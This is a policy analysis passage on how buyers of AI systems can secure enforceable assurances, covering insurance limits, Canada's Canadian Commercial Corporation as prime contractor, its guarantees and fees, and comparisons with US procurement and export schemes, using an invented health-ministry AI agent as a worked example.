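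An insurer has no financial reason to prevent losses above its policy limit, so the limit weakens its incentive just as a cap weakens a warranty. Lawmakers could require higher limits, with insurers sharing the risk in a pool and the government covering losses above the pool's capacity. Under a version of this system, American nuclear operators must carry private insurance and share any accident costs above their coverage, up to a legal limit. Public money would solve part of the capacity problem, but it would leave insurers with less of their own capital at risk.

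Insurers' record of reducing risk in other industries is mixed. In the nineteenth century, the Hartford Steam Boiler company inspected the boilers it insured, and insurers helped fund the early Underwriters Laboratories. Cyber insurers, by contrast, often relied on questionnaires until heavy ransomware losses led many to demand stronger login protection around 2020. Insurers can learn from a series of moderate losses, but waiting for losses is a poor way to learn about catastrophes.

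A liability insurer pays only when its customer is legally responsible for the harm. Munich Re acknowledges that courts have not clearly settled who is liable for AI errors. If courts rarely hold developers liable, their insurers will have little reason to demand better safeguards.

The firm that examines a developer may also have less at stake than the proposal assumes. Armilla is a coverholder at Lloyd's, which means it arranges policies for underwriters there, including Chaucer, Axis Capital and Convex, which back its policy. The underwriters will presumably monitor how carefully Armilla chooses customers, but then they too have to supervise an assessor.

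The limits on offer in 2026, €15m from Mosaic and $25m from Armilla, would cover the hospital's $10m leak but not a catastrophe costing billions. If a law required $1bn of cover now, developers might not find anyone willing to sell it. An insurer may refuse because it lacks data, not because it knows the model is dangerous. Banning the sale of uninsurable models, which supporters of compulsory insurance could defend, would then shut out careful developers as well as reckless ones. For now, compulsory cover looks more useful against leaks and costly mistakes than as a replacement for audits of catastrophic risk.

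## State agencies that sign the contract for the supplier

An insurer pays money after a failure. A government can do more for the buyer by signing the sales contract itself and hiring the developer to do the work. This makes the government the prime contractor, responsible to the buyer for the whole contract, so the buyer still has a contract with a state if the developer goes bankrupt.

Canada has had an agency for this since 1946. According to the Canadian Commercial Corporation's *Delivering Results for Canadians* (2025), the corporation (CCC) signed contracts worth $6.1bn in the year to March 2025, including sales of firefighting aircraft to six European countries and work on a Romanian nuclear reactor. The Canadian government owns CCC, which has 128 employees. (Its figures are in Canadian dollars, as are the examples here that build on them.)

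The Canadian Commercial Corporation (CCC) designed the service for government buyers, so a private hospital probably couldn't use it. A public hospital might benefit if its health ministry bought for all the country's hospitals at once, since CCC looks for sales of more than $10m.

### From the first check to the final payment

Suppose a foreign health ministry wants an AI agent to answer patients' messages at 40 public hospitals, and an invented Canadian developer will supply it for $60m over three years. Denovan Fortier (2026), in *Canada’s G2G*, explains CCC's process to exporters. The sale would go roughly like this:

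1. CCC checks the developer's integrity, finances, management and technical ability. It may visit the developer's premises, speak to past customers and read its accounts, and it examines finances more closely for larger contracts.
2. CCC helps the developer prepare a proposal and negotiates with the ministry.
3. CCC signs one contract with the ministry and, at the same time, a second with the developer. The second is a back-to-back contract, which passes the prime contractor's obligations down to the actual supplier.
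4. The developer delivers directly to the ministry and deals with it on technical questions. CCC follows progress through regular reports.
5. The ministry pays CCC, which verifies that the delivery meets the contract and then pays the developer.

The proposal is often unsolicited, so the ministry negotiates with one supplier instead of inviting bids. This is quicker, but the ministry can't compare the price or the safeguards with what a competitor would have offered.

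Suppose the developer goes bankrupt after the ministry has paid $20m, and another company wants $55m to finish the job. The ministry still owes only the remaining $40m. CCC has to pay the other $15m, because it must fulfil the contract whether or not its supplier performs. If the ministry had bought directly from the developer, it would have had to pay the extra $15m or accept an unfinished system.

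This arrangement works well for aircraft or water meters, which other companies can often supply. It may not work for an AI model, because CCC can't build one and other Canadian companies may not have one as good. If the bankrupt developer's weights are held up in court, the ministry may have to accept a different model or take money instead. A buyer that needs this specific model should ask for the right to keep running a copy if the developer fails.

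### What the guarantee legally promises

The Canadian Commercial Corporation (CCC) offers buyers a "Government of Canada guarantee of contract performance". The *Canadian Commercial Corporation Act* (1985) has no clause on such a guarantee. It makes CCC an agent of the Crown, which in Canada means the state, and allows it to export goods as a principal or as an agent. The promise to perform therefore comes from the contract CCC signs, and the state backs that promise because CCC is its agent.

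CCC's promise is more direct than an ordinary guarantee. The developer contracts with CCC, and CCC itself owes the ministry the finished system. The ministry has to show that CCC broke its contract, but it doesn't have to sue the developer first or prove that the developer can't pay.

In *For government buyers*, the Canadian Commercial Corporation (CCC) promises that a project will arrive "on time, on budget and as specified". In *CCC is Canada’s government to government contracting agency*, it promises delivery "as per the contractual terms and conditions". The second description of the guarantee is more accurate. If the contract lets the price rise with the cost of computing, a more expensive system can still comply. And if the contract doesn't limit how often the agent may give wrong answers, CCC hasn't guaranteed the agent's accuracy.

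The ministry should also find out what happens if Canada blocks the sale. Some military and dual-use technology needs an export permit, and the foreign minister decides whether to grant it. CCC has no part in that decision, so it could promise a delivery that the minister then forbids. Politics can also disrupt a sale in other ways. In 2018, the Philippines cancelled an order for 16 helicopters, placed through CCC, after Canada announced a review of how the Philippine military would use them.

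A buyer that sues over a guarantee of performance may also receive only money. Canada's Crown Liability and Proceedings Act generally prevents courts from ordering the federal Crown to carry out a contract, although they can award damages or declare what it owes. If that protection extends to CCC as the Crown's agent, a ministry that sued in Canada could get compensation but not an order to deliver. An arbitration clause might give the ministry more options.

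### Who bears the cost

CCC negotiates a fee for each contract, generally as a percentage of the contract's value, and takes account of the project's risk. Over the five years to March 2025, its fees from international sales were about 1.9% of the value of the goods and services delivered. Its fees were about 0.6% for a very large armoured-vehicle programme, which it reports separately. At 1.9%, the fee on the $60m sale would be about $1.1m. The developer would presumably try to recover this through its price, so the ministry may end up paying for the guarantee.

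If the developer defaults, it is supposed to bear the loss. Its back-to-back contract lets CCC claim up to the full value of the sale, and the developer also indemnifies CCC against extra costs. Those rights are worth little against a bankrupt company, so CCC may also require security, such as a bank guarantee, a surety bond, a claim on property or cash in trust. In the example, a $6m bond would reduce CCC's loss from $15m to $9m. CCC would need the fees from about eight similar sales to cover the remaining $9m.

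CCC's own resources are small compared with what it has promised. In March 2025 it had equity of $75m, and its suppliers still had $9.3bn of work to deliver under contracts it had signed. Its statute lets it borrow up to $90m, or more if Parliament agrees. Buyers that rely on the guarantee are therefore also relying on Canadian taxpayers, who would have to help cover a large enough default.

It is hard to tell how often CCC has had to step in. Its accounts use the term "contract remediation expenses" for the cost of completing the work, buying it again from someone else and paying lawyers. The balance sheets for March 2024 and March 2025 show no separate provision for these expenses, and the list of operating costs has no line for them. This suggests CCC didn't expect a large bill at either date.

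Some of CCC's suppliers may still have failed to perform, because CCC only records a provision when it will probably have to pay and can estimate the amount. It wouldn't record one for a supplier that delivered a year late and paid the penalties itself, or for a dispute it expected to win. The accounts do mention contingent liabilities from "certain unresolved contract issues". A ministry should ask CCC how many suppliers have defaulted in the past ten years, how long the buyers waited and what they received.

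### Why a state's signature reduces doubt

The ministry's most obvious gain is that Canada can pay. Suppose the ministry loses $10m through a breach, and thinks there is a 40% chance that a small developer would pay in full and a 95% chance that Canada would. Having Canada sign the contract raises the ministry's expected recovery from $4m to $9.5m, even if the developer is no more careful than before.

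CCC is also better placed than the ministry to put pressure on the developer. It receives the ministry's payments before the developer does, may hold security, and can sue in its own country. A foreign ministry would have to hire Canadian lawyers and might find that other creditors had already claimed the developer's assets.

Canada's reputation is also at stake. Bangladesh's agricultural development agency has signed nine contracts with CCC for potash, a fertiliser, over the past decade, and could stop buying if Canada failed to deliver. But the diplomatic relationship that encourages Canada to perform may also discourage a small country that relies on it for aid or defence from making a claim.

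A signed contract also helps with the buyer's doubt about whether the developer will keep its safeguards in the future. Anthropic's board can change its safety policy without asking customers, but CCC needs the ministry's consent to change their contract. A safeguard written into that contract therefore remains an obligation for as long as the contract runs, even if the developer changes its mind.

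CCC's willingness to sign also gives the ministry some evidence about the developer, because CCC would lose money on a bad one. In this respect it is more like an insurer than an auditor. However, CCC also wants the sale to go through. It promotes Canadian companies abroad and sets itself a yearly target for the value of contracts signed, which it beat by 60% in 2024–25. An employee who raised doubts about a developer's safeguards would make that target harder to meet. The guarantee gives CCC a reason to look for problems that could cost it money under the contract, but hardly any reason to look for others.

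### CCC does not assess AI safety

The checks CCC describes don't include testing an AI model for dangerous abilities or attacking its safeguards. Denovan Fortier writes that CCC is "not a technical expert in your products or services". In its technical check, CCC assesses whether a company has the people, equipment and experience to deliver. The invented developer could easily pass this check and still supply an agent that reveals one patient's records to another.

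CCC's proposals still come with a government endorsement of the company's "technical, managerial, and financial strength". A busy official could easily take this to mean that the Canadian government has found the agent safe.

CCC previously had no formal process for reviewing the human rights risks of its sales, although many of its customers were buying military equipment. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Report of the Auditor General of Canada to the Board of Directors* (2020) describes this gap in its account of an examination of CCC's systems in 2018, which found no significant deficiencies overall. CCC was already working on a formal process at the time and had set up a committee. It now assesses how buyers will use a product and how that use could affect human rights.

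CCC could likewise add a review of AI risks, perhaps with help from the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government research body. CCC would need to decide what to test and what result would stop a sale. Otherwise, it might examine a company's paperwork but learn little about its model.

The auditors also found that CCC didn't track what each contract cost it, so it couldn't tell whether its fees covered its costs. CCC promised to fix this by the end of 2019. The problem would matter more for AI, because CCC has decades of experience with military equipment but would have little evidence to use when pricing the risk that an AI agent fails.

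*For government buyers* lists customers in more than twenty countries and doesn't describe any of them as buying an AI model. The closest example is Panama's security ministry, which bought a system for dispatching emergency services that also sends data to identify licence plates and faces. The list is only a selection, so it doesn't prove that CCC has never sold AI. CCC's figures for information and communications technology don't help much either, because lotteries made up $224m of the $286m in contracts it signed under that heading in 2024–25.

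A first AI sale might be to the US military. A Canadian company must sell to it through the Canadian Commercial Corporation (CCC) if the contract is worth more than US$350,000, so the US government would be the buyer and would have a Canadian guarantee.

### Three promises in one AI sale

Suppose the invented developer has promised to deliver the agent by 1 September 2027 and to report any safety incident within 72 hours of discovering it. Both promises are in the ministry's contract with CCC. The developer has also published a pledge not to train any model beyond a certain risk threshold, but the contract doesn't mention this pledge.

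| Promise | Does CCC guarantee it? | What the ministry can claim | If the harm is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery by 1 September | Yes | Delivery, or payment for the delay and the extra cost of a replacement | Seldom a problem, because staff can answer messages in the meantime |
| Notice within 72 hours | Yes | Losses that prompt notice would have prevented | Money for treatment and compensation, but the injury remains |
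| No training beyond the threshold | No | Nothing under the contract | Nothing |

CCC has promised delivery by a set date for decades. If the contract sets a payment of $20,000 for each day of delay and the agent arrives 60 days late, CCC owes the ministry $1.2m and can claim the same amount from the developer. Because everyone can see whether the agent has arrived, and a late agent is still useful, the guarantee is worth nearly as much as punctual delivery, provided the daily payment covers the cost of the delay.

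Suppose the developer must tell the ministry about an incident within 72 hours of discovering it. The developer discovers that the agent has told some patients to take double their prescribed dose, but waits 20 days to report this. By the deadline the agent has harmed 30 patients, and it harms another 50 before the ministry hears about it and switches it off. If each injury costs $50,000, the total is $4m. The late notice accounts for at most $2.5m of this, because the first 30 injuries would have happened even if the developer had reported at the deadline. To recover the other $1.5m, the ministry would need a separate clause about dangerous advice.

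CCC would owe the money even if it hadn't known about the incident. But it couldn't fix the breach by hiring another company, as it could with a late delivery, because the reporting deadline would have passed. It could only pay compensation, which can't undo a permanent injury. The promise is useful mainly for getting the developer to report on time, so the contract needs a penalty large enough to deter it from staying silent.

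The ministry might also never learn that a notice was late, because CCC follows progress through the developer's own reports and is unlikely to notice a fault the developer leaves out. To find out, the ministry would need its own assessor or access to the agent's logs.

Copying the same deadline into both contracts could also delay warnings. If the developer has 72 hours to tell CCC, and CCC has another 72 hours to tell the ministry, a warning could take six days without either breaching its contract. The developer should have to notify the ministry and CCC at the same time.

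If the developer breaks its pledge by training a model beyond the threshold in 2028, the ministry can't rely on CCC's guarantee, because CCC has still delivered everything it promised. The ministry might have a claim if CCC's proposal had presented the pledge as a fact about how the company works, but that would be a different and harder case.

The ministry could ask CCC to put the pledge in the contract. CCC might refuse, because it would have to answer for research on models that the ministry isn't buying. Even if CCC agreed, the ministry might have no loss to claim for if the new model harmed people elsewhere, which is also a problem with warranties. And compensation would come far too late if criminals used the model to kill thousands of people.

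A fixed penalty would avoid the need to prove a loss, but it would have to be large to change the developer's behaviour. If the developer expects to earn $500m from the new model, a $5m penalty is a minor expense. The ministry would do better to ask for notice before training starts, an outside check of the developer's computing records, and the right to leave. These terms can have some effect before harm occurs. The ministry could have CCC guarantee them, like any other safeguard, by getting them into the contract.

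### Other ways for governments and intermediaries to take part

The Canadian Commercial Corporation's *What is Canada's Government-to-Government (G2G) Contracting?* presents Canada's approach as distinctive because most countries support exporters with loans, guarantees and insurance. That is broadly fair, but the United States also signs contracts with foreign governments when it sells them weapons. Buyers may confuse the arrangements in the table because most involve a government and several involve a guarantee.

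| Arrangement | Who signs with the buyer | Who answers to the buyer if the developer fails |
|---|---|---|
| CCC | CCC | CCC, for everything in the contract |
| US Foreign Military Sales | The US government | The US government, but it promises little about the product |
| US General Services Administration | The developer or a reseller, on terms the agency negotiated | The developer or reseller |
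| Private reseller | The reseller, often with the developer's own terms attached | The reseller, within those terms and its ability to pay |
| Export-credit guarantee | The developer | The developer |
| American AI Exports Program | The companies in an export consortium | Those companies |

Foreign Military Sales looks most like the Canadian system. The foreign government signs a Letter of Offer and Acceptance with the United States, which supplies the equipment from its own stocks or buys it from a manufacturer. But under the letter's standard terms, the United States promises much less than CCC does. Its own warranty covers only the buyer's ownership of the goods. If it has obtained a warranty from the manufacturer, it will enforce that warranty for the buyer. It promises its best efforts on price and delivery dates, but the buyer has to pay the full cost even if this exceeds the estimate.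 The United States can also cancel when its national interest requires it.

If the health ministry's agent were supplied on these terms and arrived 60 days late, the ministry probably couldn't claim anything for the delay. It would still benefit from American experience in managing contractors, because the United States generally buys for foreign customers under the same rules as for its own forces. But a contract with a state doesn't always include a guarantee of performance.

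The General Services Administration (GSA) works for buyers, negotiating prices and terms that US federal agencies can use. In August 2025 it arranged for them to get ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year. OpenAI owes its duties to the government as a customer, and GSA doesn't promise a veterans' hospital that it will step in if OpenAI fails. But it can use the government's size to get better terms than a single hospital could, such as OpenAI's higher liability for government customers.

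A private reseller may sign the contract with the hospital as the prime contractor. The hospital should check whether the reseller accepts responsibility for the model or only passes on the developer's terms. If the contract caps the reseller's liability at a year's fees, the hospital gets hardly any more protection and has a second company to deal with.

An export-credit guarantee usually protects the lender if the buyer doesn't pay. Suppose a bank lends the health ministry $50m to buy the agent, and a government agency guarantees the loan. If the ministry stops paying, the agency repays the bank. The ministry gets nothing from the guarantee if the agent doesn't work, and may still have to repay the loan.

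Canada runs its export-credit schemes through a separate agency, Export Development Canada. Its *Canada Account Annual Report 2024-2025* describes loans, guarantees and insurance, which the law limits to a total of $100bn, with public funds to meet the obligations. Export Development Canada can also arrange financing for a CCC sale. The ministry could then have two Canadian agencies on the same project, with CCC promising it a working system and Export Development Canada protecting its lender. Some export-credit agencies also back banks that issue performance bonds, which protect the buyer.

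President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications, and the government selects some packages for support, which can include diplomatic help, loans and loan guarantees. A foreign ministry that buys a selected package signs with the companies, because the order does not make the US government the seller. The ministry should ask which company is responsible for the whole system, since each supplier may blame another if the model fails because of a fault in the data system.

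The package must include measures to secure the models, which may lead the companies to take security more seriously. But selection for the programme doesn't give the buyer a claim against the United States if those measures fail.

### Canada as part-owner of Cohere

In October 2026, the Canadian government announced it would invest up to $1.6bn in Cohere, a Canadian AI developer. Global News reports that the money will come in stages and that private investors, including Nvidia and Germany's Schwarz Group, are also taking part. In return, Cohere has promised to create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada, commit at least $1.7bn to computing infrastructure by 2030, keep its headquarters in the country and continue working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

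Suppose Cohere later sold an AI system to the health ministry through CCC. Canada would be both the seller and a part-owner of the supplier. It might also be a customer, since it already has an agreement with Cohere on using AI in its public services. The government that vouched for Cohere would gain from the sale, and would lose if a public dispute reduced the value of its investment.

This would weaken CCC's endorsement more than its guarantee. If Canada would support Cohere whatever CCC's checks found, the ministry would learn nothing from hearing that Cohere had passed them. But Canada would still owe the ministry a working system and could afford to pay. The ministry could reasonably ignore the endorsement and rely on the contract.

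Ownership might even make delivery of the system more likely. Canada would have a reason to keep Cohere in business, and it could withhold the next stage of funding if the company neglected a foreign customer. Any further influence would depend on the size of Canada's stake and whether it had a say over the board.

The conflict would be most serious if the two sides disagreed about whether a breach had occurred. Suppose Cohere discovered that its agent had sent patients dangerous advice but decided this was an ordinary error, not a "safety incident" that it had to report within 72 hours. CCC would have two reasons to take Cohere's side, because agreeing with the ministry that there was a breach would require it to pay and would confirm bad news about a company its owner had invested in.

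CCC is a separate corporation with its own board, and it may handle such a dispute fairly. But the ministry can't count on CCC's independence, because CCC's statute requires it to follow directions from the minister responsible for CCC, who belongs to the government that made the investment.

Cohere's promises to the Canadian government wouldn't protect the ministry either. Most concern jobs and investment, and the company will report on them to Canada. Cohere has also published a safety framework, but the ministry could enforce it through CCC only if the contract included it.

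The ministry could protect itself by asking Canada to disclose its stake and by choosing its own assessor for the model. It should also insist that an arbitrator from outside Canada decide disputes about incidents. Canada might resist giving a foreign assessor access to a company that it supports partly for the sake of national independence. In that case, the ministry could ask for the assessor's conclusions without the technical details, or buy from a supplier whose guarantor doesn't own it.
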